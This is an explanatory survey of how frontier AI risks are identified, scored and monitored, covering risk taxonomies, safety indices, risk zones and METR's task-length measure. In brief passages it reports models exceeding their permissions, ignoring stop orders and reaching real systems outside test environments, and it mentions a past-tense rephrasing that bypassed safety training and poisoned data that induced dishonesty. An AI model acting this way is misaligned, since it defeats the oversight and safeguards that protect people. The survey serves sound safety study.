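# Identifying, Scoring and Monitoring the Risks of General-Purpose AI as Its Capabilities Change

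## What it means to assess a risk that keeps changing

Assessing a risk means finding out what harm a product or activity could cause, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, so that people can decide whether to go ahead and with what precautions. General-purpose AI is a fairly new subject for risk assessment. General-purpose models and systems perform many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing code or operating a computer, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as playing chess. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best systems improve from month to month (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), while a major law usually takes years to draft and pass. Companies also connect their models to new tools and offer them to new users, so an assessment may be out of date within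 months.

Some writers speak of "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, a loose term that can mean a machine that matches people at most mental work or one far beyond them. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) summarises a 2023 review of this literature by McLean and colleagues, who found only 16 articles to include. Philosophical discussion was by far the most common method, definitions were unclear and there was no standard terminology. Most of the evidence on assessing and monitoring risk concerns today's most capable general-purpose models, whatever name a writer gives them.

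### Risk as expected harm

Companies and regulators borrow from standards that define risk in two different ways. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives priority to the safety definition for frontier AI because the main aim of managing risk in that field is to protect people.

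The safety definition turns easily into a formula. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposal for monitoring AI systems in use, define risk as expected harm:

R = Σ P(outcome) × L(outcome)

Here P is the probability of an outcome and L is the loss it would cause, in money, lives or some other measure. R is the sum of P times L over all possible outcomes.

In an invented example, criminals use a general-purpose model to help break into company payment systems. They make 1,000 attempts in a year, one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and each success costs the victim $10 million. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.001 × $10 million, or $10 million. The next year a better model doubles the success rate, and because it is also easier to use, attempts grow to 5,000.

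| Situation | Attempts per year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 0.1% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Only the success rate rises | 1,000 | 0.2% | $10 million | $20 million |
| Only the attempts rise | 5,000 | 0.1% | $10 million | $50 million |
| Both rise | 5,000 | 0.2% | $10 million | $100 million |

Expected loss has grown tenfold because the model's skill has doubled and the number of attempts has grown fivefold. The worst outcome of any one attempt is still a $10 million theft, so a reviewer who considered only the severity of a single attack would reach the same assessment in both years. Testing only the model's skill would reveal the doubling but miss the larger factor, the growth in attempts.

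The formula treats a guaranteed loss of $10 million a year as equal to a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 trillion, though few governments would see them as the same problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate tradition, rooted in arms control, in which some risks are intolerable and call for prohibition whatever result the formula gives.

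Another problem is that nobody observes R. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that an assessor using their method can't see the loss function or the probabilities and has to infer the state of the risk from how a system behaves. Jackson and colleagues find that most analysis of catastrophic risks is still qualitative, with few ways to assign a probability to a scenario. In practice, the formula is most useful as a checklist that shows which factors an assessor has measured and which the assessor has guessed or left out.

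### The parts of a risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a model that can find flaws in payment software. A threat model is more specific. It describes who or what could cause a harm with an AI system, and by what steps. For the invented thefts, it would name the criminals, the software they attack, the steps from first access to the transfer of money, and which of those steps the model helps with. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that a system is safe, compares the threat model to the "hazardous event", a similar idea from older safety fields. People do not yet agree on which hazards belong on the list. The same paper asks whether an AI system is a hazard whenever its stated goal differs from what its makers intended, or only when it is also superintelligent and scheming.

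Exposure is the extent to which people, property or institutions come within reach of a hazard. The 5,000 attempts in the example are a rough measure of it.

A model's capability is what it can do, and how well, under given conditions. Its propensity is how likely it is to do something harmful that it is able to do. Capability usually matters more when a criminal misuses a model, because the criminal supplies the intent. Propensity matters a great deal when a model acts for hours with little supervision. A model's propensity can change while its measured capability stays almost the same. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored close to more reliable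 models on standard tests, so those tests alone would not have revealed the change.

Uplift is how much using an AI system increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have the system with people who have, for instance, only the internet. If criminals would succeed in 0.05% of attempts with a search engine and 0.2% with the system, the uplift is 0.15 percentage points.

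A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of a harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, running a classifier (a program that screens the model's inputs and outputs), limiting who has access, or protecting the model from theft. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If a classifier stops four in five of the 5,000 attempts, 1,000 get through and the expected loss falls from $100 million to $20 million. This estimate holds only if the blocked attempts would have succeeded as often as the rest. If the classifier stops clumsy attackers but misses skilled ones, the expected loss is more than $20 million. Safeguards can also fail in ways that nobody tested. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got round a model's safety training.

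A risk estimate also depends on what the system is compared with. Absolute risk is the total expected harm involving a system. Marginal risk is the part that one developer's system adds to the risk from other available systems. Suppose, leaving safeguards aside, that criminals could switch to a rival model and still succeed in 0.18% of their 5,000 attempts. The expected loss without the new model would then be $90 million. The new model's absolute risk is $100 million, so its marginal risk is $10 million.

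Some companies state the risk they will accept in marginal terms, meaning the risk a new model adds to what already exists. There is a fair argument for this, since withholding a model that adds $10 million in expected loss would prevent only that amount. But each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn each release such a model, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk while total expected loss grows by $100 million. A regulator who cares about the total therefore also needs the absolute figure.

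### Why one assessment does not last

In conventional risk management, an assessor writes down what a product is intended for, who will use it and where, and then works out how it could fail. Jackson and colleagues trace the numerical form of this approach to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which analysts broke a nuclear accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. The method depends on naming the failures beforehand, which is broadly possible for a reactor or an aircraft but much harder for a system that answers whatever anyone types into it.

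The first difficulty is that general-purpose AI is open-ended. A developer has to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and methods for doing so are immature. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios, and that the main AI risk standards predate frontier models and address narrow systems.

New versions of a model bring new abilities, and developers cannot always predict which ones. A model can also improve without becoming larger. Much of the recent progress has come from further training after the main training run, and from giving a model more computing power while it works on an answer. An assessment of one version is weaker evidence about the next than it seems, because the next version may differ in a way that changes the risk.

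Tools and permissions can change the risk even when the model stays the same. A model, such as GPT-5, is the trained program; a system, such as ChatGPT, is the model together with its interface, filters, memory and connections to other software. A model with no connections can draft a fraudulent email, but with an email account and a browser it can also send the message, read the reply and try again. Jackson and colleagues therefore take the whole system as the thing to assess. A company may add such connections months after the release, when the original assessment is already complete.

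Some of the risk also comes before release, from internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it. Employees may give the model access to source code or let it run experiments before launch, and an assessment done at launch comes too late to cover that use. Outsiders can do little to fill the gap because, as Bengio and colleagues note, leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones, and people outside know little about how the companies use them.

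Banerjee and Raju conclude that a model does not have a fixed level of risk. The probabilities in the formula depend on the model, the people using it and the conditions of use, and any of these can change while the others stay the same.

### The cycle of assessment

A risk that keeps changing has to be assessed repeatedly, in a loop. Published versions divide the process differently. Ziosi and colleagues follow ISO 31000 through planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Bengio and colleagues use three stages: identification, analysis and evaluation, and mitigation, with governance (who is responsible, and what they record and report) at the centre. For a changing risk, a finer division is easier to follow: identify, measure, score, compare with a threshold, act, monitor, reassess.

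Identifying a risk means finding the hazards and writing the threat models, often with the help of a published classification of AI risks. The next step is to measure the risk. For the payment thefts, testers might build copies of payment software and see how far the model gets in breaking into them. A poor result means little unless the testers have tried hard to draw out the model's full ability with tools, prompting or extra training. This is called elicitation, and when it is weak, a model looks safer than it is. A test can also reach saturation, where models score so high that it no longer registers improvement. By late 2025, leading models were already scoring above 90% on a well-known set of undergraduate-level exam questions, which left little room to measure further gains.

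Scoring uses the measurements to judge a risk's likelihood and severity. The assessor then compares the result with a limit. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards or a new assessment. A risk tier is one of a few ranked classes for models or risks, each with its own requirements. Several AI companies have built their safety frameworks around such tiers. Many of these frameworks consist of if-then commitments, in which the company commits to taking a stated measure if a model reaches a stated ability.

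A capability threshold is convenient because a company can test for it before release, but it covers only one part of the expected-loss calculation. In the table row where only the number of attempts rises, expected loss goes from $10 million to $50 million with no change in the model's ability. A capability threshold would not detect that increase, so someone also has to monitor how people use the system.

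Risk assessment continues after someone acts on a result, whether by adding a safeguard, restricting access or delaying a release. Monitoring involves collecting evidence from real use, including reports of incidents and near misses. Reassessment may happen on a schedule or after a trigger such as a new version, a new tool or an unexpected incident, and it can lead back to any earlier step. For example, a rise in thefts might call for a better filter, or it might mean that the threat model left out a group of attackers.

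### Acting early or acting late

Even a well-run cycle leaves policymakers with a hard choice about when to act, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work or that do harm, but people may suffer while policymakers wait for conclusive evidence.

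Part of the delay is statistical. In the first year of the invented example, the expected number of successful thefts is one. If the thefts are independent, chance alone will produce two or more in about one year in four. An investigator who sees two thefts therefore cannot tell whether the risk has doubled or the year was unlucky, and may need several years of records to find out. By then the model will probably be obsolete. Changes in the risk of rarer, more severe harms are even harder to detect, because there may be no records until the first disaster.

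Both kinds of mistake have real examples. Some regulators decided which models need stricter treatment by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers then found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the models run, which may make the rule less effective. Waiting for evidence can also be a mistake, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained program), anyone can download them and nobody can recall them. If evidence of danger arrives a month later, it is too late to withdraw that model.

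In 2025, several companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would give meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards rather than wait for proof either way. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, warns that waiting is dangerous because clear evidence may arrive too late to act on.

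One response is to decide beforehand what evidence will prompt what action. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies set if-then triggers for stricter controls and review their arrangements every three or six months, looking at incidents, near misses and model updates. He has not tested the scheme. Its advantage over a single decision is that a regulator who has to revisit a rule in six months can act on weaker evidence, because a mistake will do less damage. But the triggers depend on good measurements. If testers fail to draw out an ability, or use a saturated test, the stricter controls will never be triggered. A six-month review is also of little help with irreversible harm, where the case for acting early is strongest.

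## Classifying and scoring many risks at once

The invented payment thefts involve one hazard and one threat model. A regulator has to follow dozens of hazards, from voice-cloning fraud to help with biological weapons, and divide limited staff and money among them. To do this, it needs a set of categories and a way to compare them. Some researchers sort risks by the harm they cause, and others describe each risk using a fixed set of properties. A third approach is to run the same tests on many models and repeat them as new models appear.

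### Five areas of impact

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) sorts risks by what they damage and leaves out military uses of AI. The report, published in November, is part of a planned annual series from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Staff of Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu contributed to it, as did academics and standards bodies.

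The first of its five areas is misuse and crime, which covers fraud, cyberattacks and access to dangerous knowledge. Since April 2025, for example, the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers used AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials. The second area, information integrity, covers false and synthetic content that distorts public debate, such as a deepfake video claiming that a candidate in Ireland's 2025 presidential election had withdrawn. Critical system risks, the third area, come from failures, attacks or overreliance once AI is part of infrastructure, public services or important decisions. Social cognition and structural risks, the fourth, build up slowly through work, education and long-term dependence on AI tools. The last area, catastrophic and existential risks, covers loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread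 of dangerous capabilities.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database that classifies each risk by cause and by subject. Its first version, in 2024, gathered 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications. The causal categories record whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after the AI's release. Each risk is also assigned to one of seven subject areas, such as misinformation or privacy and security.

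*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sorts risks into three classes by where they arise. Inherent risks lie in models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. Application risks come from using AI. Derivative risks come from its wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, and include the possibility that AI escapes human control. The framework then grades risks by the setting in which the AI is used, how intelligent the system is and how widely it is used. The framework is voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects regulators to use it as a benchmark.

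Each arrangement suits a different user. An engineer can act on TC260's list directly, because the framework pairs classes of risk with technical countermeasures. A ministry deciding whom to protect learns more from a list of impacts. The entries also reflect who compiled the list. TC260's inherent risks include some countries using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, which an American committee would probably not classify as a safety problem.

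### What the ratings rest on

Qiao and colleagues rate each risk area on the evidence for it and its severity. They use safety tests to show what models could do and incident records to show harm that has already happened. For slow or extreme risks, where neither provides much evidence, they rely on experts and institutions.

The test evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Frontier models carried out multi-step attacks on their own on practice networks without active defenders, but they could not yet complete a full attack against a well-defended target. The evidence that some models exceed their permissions or ignore an order to stop is not fully independent. The report cites *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a set of tests by Tong, Zhao and colleagues, for this finding, and Zeng Yi and Lu Enmeng worked on both publications.

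For incidents, the report relies on a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The monitor collects incidents and hazards from news stories, and it recorded about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Qiao and colleagues warn that these figures depend on press coverage and on the software that groups the stories, so they do not show how fast the actual number of incidents is growing.

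Evidence on slow effects is harder to interpret. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. It could not separate AI's share of the fall from that of other changes in hiring. An experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils gives firmer evidence of cause. Pupils who practised mathematics with a tool that could give them answers did better in practice, but in an exam without the tool they scored about 17% lower than pupils who had never had it.

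| Area | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents, growing fast; strongest for fraud and cyberattacks | Substantial harm now, with incident counts still climbing |
| Information integrity | False content is spreading; tools to detect and trace it are unreliable | Substantial harm now, reaching more people |
| Critical systems | More high-risk uses, with more chance of failure and overreliance | Harm is growing and could become large |
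| Social cognition and structure | Slow changes in work, education and thinking, still emerging | Little harm so far, but it accumulates |
| Catastrophic and existential | Little real-world exposure; mainly capability tests and expert opinion | First actual harms; potentially severe consequences |

These ratings are given in words, with no numerical scale. The severity entry for misuse partly repeats the number of incidents, which is a matter of likelihood, so a reader cannot tell whether the harm consists of many small frauds or a few enormous ones. The lack of a scale will matter more as the series continues. If nobody has defined the difference between "substantial" and "increasing" harm, next year's writers could change a rating when the risk has stayed the same, or keep it when the risk has become worse.

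### From a rating to a response

Qiao and colleagues set priorities by comparing particular situations, since two risks in the same area may need different treatment. They judge urgency by how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. They judge potential consequences by how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

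Urgent problems whose individual incidents stay local, such as a wave of thefts from single companies, call for rapid containment. If the model used in those thefts could also bring down a national payment system, the harm might spread widely before anyone could reverse it. Developers should then test for the dangerous ability before deployment, set capability thresholds in advance and keep the means to take over, roll back or shut down the system. Harm that spreads widely but builds up slowly calls for long-term monitoring and early adjustment. Everything else calls for routine management and periodic review. The right response to a risk can change as capabilities spread or safeguards improve.

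The rule is sensible when slow changes are reversible, but some are not. Suppose a profession gradually hands its difficult work to AI and stops training young people to do it. Under the rule, this change would be monitored because it is slow. But after 20 years, few people may be left who could teach the skill, and it would be too late to adjust. Because the rule counts irreversibility as one part of potential consequences, it does not separate slow changes that people can undo from those they cannot.

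### Seven properties of a catastrophic risk

A finer description can bring out such differences. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk by seven properties, much as some psychiatrists describe a patient along several scales instead of giving a single diagnosis:

- **Intent:** whether someone causes the harm deliberately or by accident.
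- **Competency:** whether the AI succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do want.
- **Entity:** whether a human, an AI or a combination of the two causes the harm.
- **Polarity:** whether one agent causes it, or several interact so that nobody can trace the harm to one of them.
- **Linearity:** whether causes follow one another in a chain, or feedback and cascades turn a small disturbance into a large one.
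- **Reach:** whether the harm stays mainly with those involved in the activity or spills over to third parties.
- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect, as when mass unemployment leads to political instability.

Chin applies them to six commonly discussed risks. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
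|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single | Linear | Internal | First |
| Cyber offence | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single | Linear | Internal | First |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single | Linear | Internal | First |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Multiple | Non-linear | Internal | First |
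| Environmental | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | External | First |
| Geopolitical | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | External | Second |

The properties are useful because Chin links them to precautions. Identity checks on customers help against intentional harm, while clear accountability and investigation of failures help against accidents. For non-linear risks, Chin recommends methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which can be used to find dangerous interactions across a whole system as well as broken parts. An assessor can use an unfamiliar risk's properties to look up precautions before anyone has agreed on a name for it.

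Some of the labels in Chin's summary table are doubtful. Chin defines harm as internal when it stays mostly with the people directly involved, but applies this label to biological attacks and to an AI takeover that ends in human extinction, where nearly all the victims would be bystanders. For gradual loss of control, Chin's detailed discussion allows competency and order to vary, while the summary table gives each a single value. The seven properties also omit probability and severity, so CBRN and cyber offence differ in only one column. A risk's profile can suggest what kind of precaution to take, but it cannot show which risk should be funded first.

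Chin adds a second method, which traces the steps from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that performs many tasks well. Businesses adopt it widely because it is useful, and it displaces people from paid work. Some then cannot afford basic needs, and people in general lose influence over how they live. Few would want to remove the hazard, since the same abilities bring most of the benefits. Chin therefore places most precautions at later steps, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs. For sudden loss of control, the main precaution comes at the first step, where developers would have to halt work before a model became dangerously capable.

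Chin compares the gradual case to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share indices fell and rebounded within half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in value. A years-long shift to automated trading had made the crash possible. Monitoring slow risks and adjusting in time is difficult because the warning signs in a non-linear system may stay small until shortly before the damage, so the people watching may see no reason to act.

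### Scoring models with the same tests

A risk profile gives no information about a particular model. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, scores individual models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025. The report covers models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

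Models receive capability scores from tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, and safety scores from tests of behaviour, such as how often they refuse harmful requests. A Risk Index summarises the danger in each domain. Concordia AI also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier". If C is a model's capability score and S its safety score, model i is on this frontier when there is no other model j for which

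C_j > C_i and S_j < S_i

In words, no other model is both more capable and less safe.

A simplified, hypothetical index could combine the two kinds of score by multiplying a model's capability by the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse. This is not Concordia AI's formula.

| Model | Capability | Harmful requests refused | Index | Index without safeguards | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
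| A | 90 | 80% | 18 | 90 | Yes |
| B | 30 | 40% | 18 | 30 | No |
| C | 60 | 30% | 42 | 60 | Yes |

Models A and B have the same index because A is dangerous but well guarded, while B is weak and poorly guarded. If somebody finds a way around the safeguards, A becomes five times as risky by this measure, while B's risk less than doubles.

The frontier column also needs careful reading. The most capable model in any group is always on the frontier, however safe it is. That is why A is on it despite having the best safeguards of the three. B is off it because C is both more capable and less safe. Concordia AI found that most models on its frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This is partly because the rule favors capable models, and reasoning models score far higher on capability. Their safety scores are more informative. They were roughly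 the same as those of other models, so safeguards had not improved along with ability.

Over the year to the report, the highest Risk Index that any model had reached rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control. These running maximums cannot fall, and a single high-risk release can raise them even in a year when most developers improve. Among individual model families, GPT and Claude had low indexes throughout, while the indexes for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell in three of the four domains. Grok's index climbed sharply in loss of control, and Hunyuan's in biological risks.

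The individual test results are more informative than the index. On a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, the top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year. Four models outperformed human experts at finding mistakes in biological laboratory protocols. Safeguards varied widely. On one set of harmful biological questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. Concordia AI uses models' honesty in tests as an early warning sign of loss of control, because a dishonest model might misreport its abilities or intentions. The 50% rise in that index therefore does not mean that developers were losing control of their models 50% more often. All these results describe models that are now more than a year old.

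### Lines and zones

The joint risk management framework from Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, links results to action, which a score alone does not do. Its second version (July 2026) defines red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger precautions. These lead to three risk tiers, called the green, yellow and red zones. Developers can deploy a model in the green zone with standard measures. A model in the yellow zone needs extra safeguards and specific authorisation, and one in the red zone calls for restrictions on deployment or even on further development.

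*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the zones to models whose weights anyone can download. It is a joint project of Concordia AI and Z.AI, which builds such models. A developer may fully release a green-zone model if the risk remains acceptable even after someone removes its safety training. For a yellow-zone model, the options include a staged release, access for approved researchers, or keeping the model on the developer's own servers for now. A red-zone model stays unreleased until a new evaluation. If new evidence puts a released model in the red zone, the developer cannot recall it, and the response shifts to everyone else who hosts, adapts or uses it.

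Assessors choose the zone by weighing four factors: the deployment environment (where and under what controls people use the model), the threat source (whoever or whatever could trigger the harm), the enabling capability (the ability that makes the harm possible), and societal resilience (how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm). A model crosses a threshold when the first three together outpace societal resilience. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement and give no formula.

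This accounts for facts that a capability score omits, but it makes decisions hard to check. Two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones, and neither could point to a calculation error by the other. The resilience factor also raises a problem for open weights. Tse and colleagues accept that the same ability may be tolerable in one society and not in another, depending on its defences, but open weights become available to every society at once. Unless the developer can keep the weights out of poorly defended countries, the threshold should be based on the weakest defences, which would make it much stricter than one based on average defences.

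Shanghai AI Laboratory has published test results alongside the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) covered seven areas of risk and found no model over the yellow line for cyber offence or for uncontrolled AI research and development. It also found that newer models had gradually worse safety scores in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion between AI agents.

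Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a February update, tested 13 models and re-examined five of the seven areas. Making 1% to 5% of a model's training examples faulty was enough to cause dishonesty on unrelated subjects. In hacking exercises, models solved many easy and moderate challenges but failed those that needed long plans, and they seldom recovered from a mistake. In November, Qiao and colleagues cited frontier models that had carried out multi-step attacks unaided. The two findings come from different models and tests, so they do not establish a trend, but the best systems no longer have the limit that Liu and colleagues found in February.

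The February update did not reassess collusion or biological and chemical risks, so the measurements for its seven areas come from different dates. A dashboard should give the date of each score, since the oldest entry may be the one that most needs attention.

### Overlapping categories and new ones

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which models under test had reached real systems outside the test environment. Qiao and colleagues discuss these incidents under catastrophic and existential risks. TC260 lists this kind of event both as an inherent risk, because the model departs from expected behaviour, and as an application risk, because an AI agent carries out a cyberattack on its own. Chin's scheme would allow the incidents to be classified as cyber offence or as an early stage of sudden loss of control.

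Some of this overlap is unavoidable because real events have several causes and effects. Qiao and colleagues' list adds to it, because four of the areas are kinds of harm and the fifth is defined mainly by size. A criminal attack that shut down a power grid for weeks would count as both misuse and a critical system failure, and also as a catastrophe if enough people died. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that one incident often involves several areas, and classify by the main impact.

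Giving incidents more than one label can make counts misleading, though it causes no problem when people only search the database. Suppose 100 incidents carry 150 labels, and 75 of those labels are for fraud. Fraud then makes up half the labels but occurs in three-quarters of the incidents. The percentages in the report's breakdown of harms in the OECD data are shares of labels, not incidents.

Every classification also needs a way to add unforeseen risks. TC260 adds them by revising its framework every year. Wen explains in China Daily that the 2024 version covered inherent and application risks, and the 2025 version added derivative risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European standards project in China, records that the 2025 version also introduced the principles for grading risks. The 2026 version has separate categories for AI agents and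 for robots and other embodied systems. The agent category already covers specific problems, such as a stolen identity or a corrupted memory.

Liu and colleagues keep their main headings stable and add experiments beneath them. Their February update places tests of AI agents interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, under the existing heading of uncontrolled AI research and development. The MIT repository draws on published classifications, so it can include a risk only after someone has described it in print. It later added a subcategory for risks from interactions between AI agents.

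Tse and colleagues require stronger evidence before listing a risk. They leave out loss of control and systemic risks because they see no substantial evidence that releasing model weights makes these worse, and they will add them if such evidence appears. This keeps speculation out, but it means waiting for evidence about releases that nobody can reverse. A provisional category with a modest testing requirement would be a small burden by comparison.

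### What a single score hides

Adding a risk category can change a composite score, which averages or otherwise combines several results, even when the model has not changed. If a model scores 80 for safety in each of three categories, its average is 80. If a fourth category is added and the model scores 40 in it, the average drops to 70. Whoever maintains a long-running index therefore has to recalculate the old scores each time a category is added, or mark a break in the series. Recalculation may be impossible if the older models are no longer available to test.

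Averages also let strength in one area compensate for weakness in another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which grades AI companies, gave Anthropic a C+ overall, with an A- for sharing information and a D for existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems. OpenAI also received a C+ overall and a D for existential safety. Someone who cares mainly about extreme risks would learn almost nothing from either overall grade. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), existential safety was still the weakest area, with no company scoring above C-.

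Compensation of this kind is dangerous in a release decision, because good behaviour on chemical questions does not protect people from a model that helps with a biological weapon. The zones of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI avoid this problem because crossing a red line in one domain is enough to suspend a release, whatever the results in the others. Concordia AI's monitoring platform also reports a separate index for each of its four domains, but each index still combines capability and safeguards. Tse and colleagues would judge an open-weight model by the most that a skilled and well-funded group could get out of it after further training. In the invented table, that is closer to the column without safeguards than to the index.

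An index's indicators and weights reflect the values of whoever makes it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the summer index on 37 indicators in six categories. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not complete the accompanying survey, so the reviewers had less information about them. Axios also notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. This is no reason to dismiss the grades, but a publisher with other priorities might have given more weight to present harms and ranked the companies differently.

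Index builders have a reasonable answer to many of these criticisms. Concordia AI argues that developers' assessments of their own models lack common standards and independent checks, and that one-off outside tests do not track changes over time. Repeating the same imperfect test on every developer's models can at least reveal a sudden change and show where to look more closely. But this defence depends on the quality of the tests. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), discussing the previous version of TC260's framework, called the science of measuring AI safety relatively immature in China and elsewhere. An index built on weak tests may give consistent results while missing the same danger every quarter.

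Indices can also show how much improvement is achievable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' written safety policies, including the capability thresholds in them. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice already in use at any of its competitors would reach 54%. Companies cannot easily dismiss as unrealistic what a competitor already does, which is a strong argument for this kind of scoring. But the score measures the quality of a policy, so a company could raise it by rewriting a document without making its models any safer. Estimating how likely those models are to cause harm requires assigning probabilities to each step of a threat model.

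## Tracking capability over time: METR's task-length measure

Any estimate of the probability of harm depends partly on what a model can do. Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to how fast capabilities change, because models eventually score near the maximum on a test, and scores on its replacement aren't comparable. METR, a research non-profit, compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it achieves a given success rate.

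*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's chart of it became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law and that it helped start calls to slow AI development.

### How METR arrives at a number

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task while being timed. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow worker than an ordinary average does. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that a typical task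 had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times, in some cases because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

The models then attempt the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model gets software tools and makes six independent attempts at every task. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and human reviewers check the ones where the model may have cheated.

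Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. For each model, the equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time for a task in minutes and p is the model's chance of completing it. A higher α means a more capable model, and β measures how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes.

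METR estimated in August 2025 that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The forum user tdo (2025) pointed out at the time, in *tdko's Shortform*, that its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. Those two points determine the whole curve (α ≈ 4.01, β ≈ 0.565), which gives a success rate for any task length.

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
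| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average over different tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

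### From minutes to a working week

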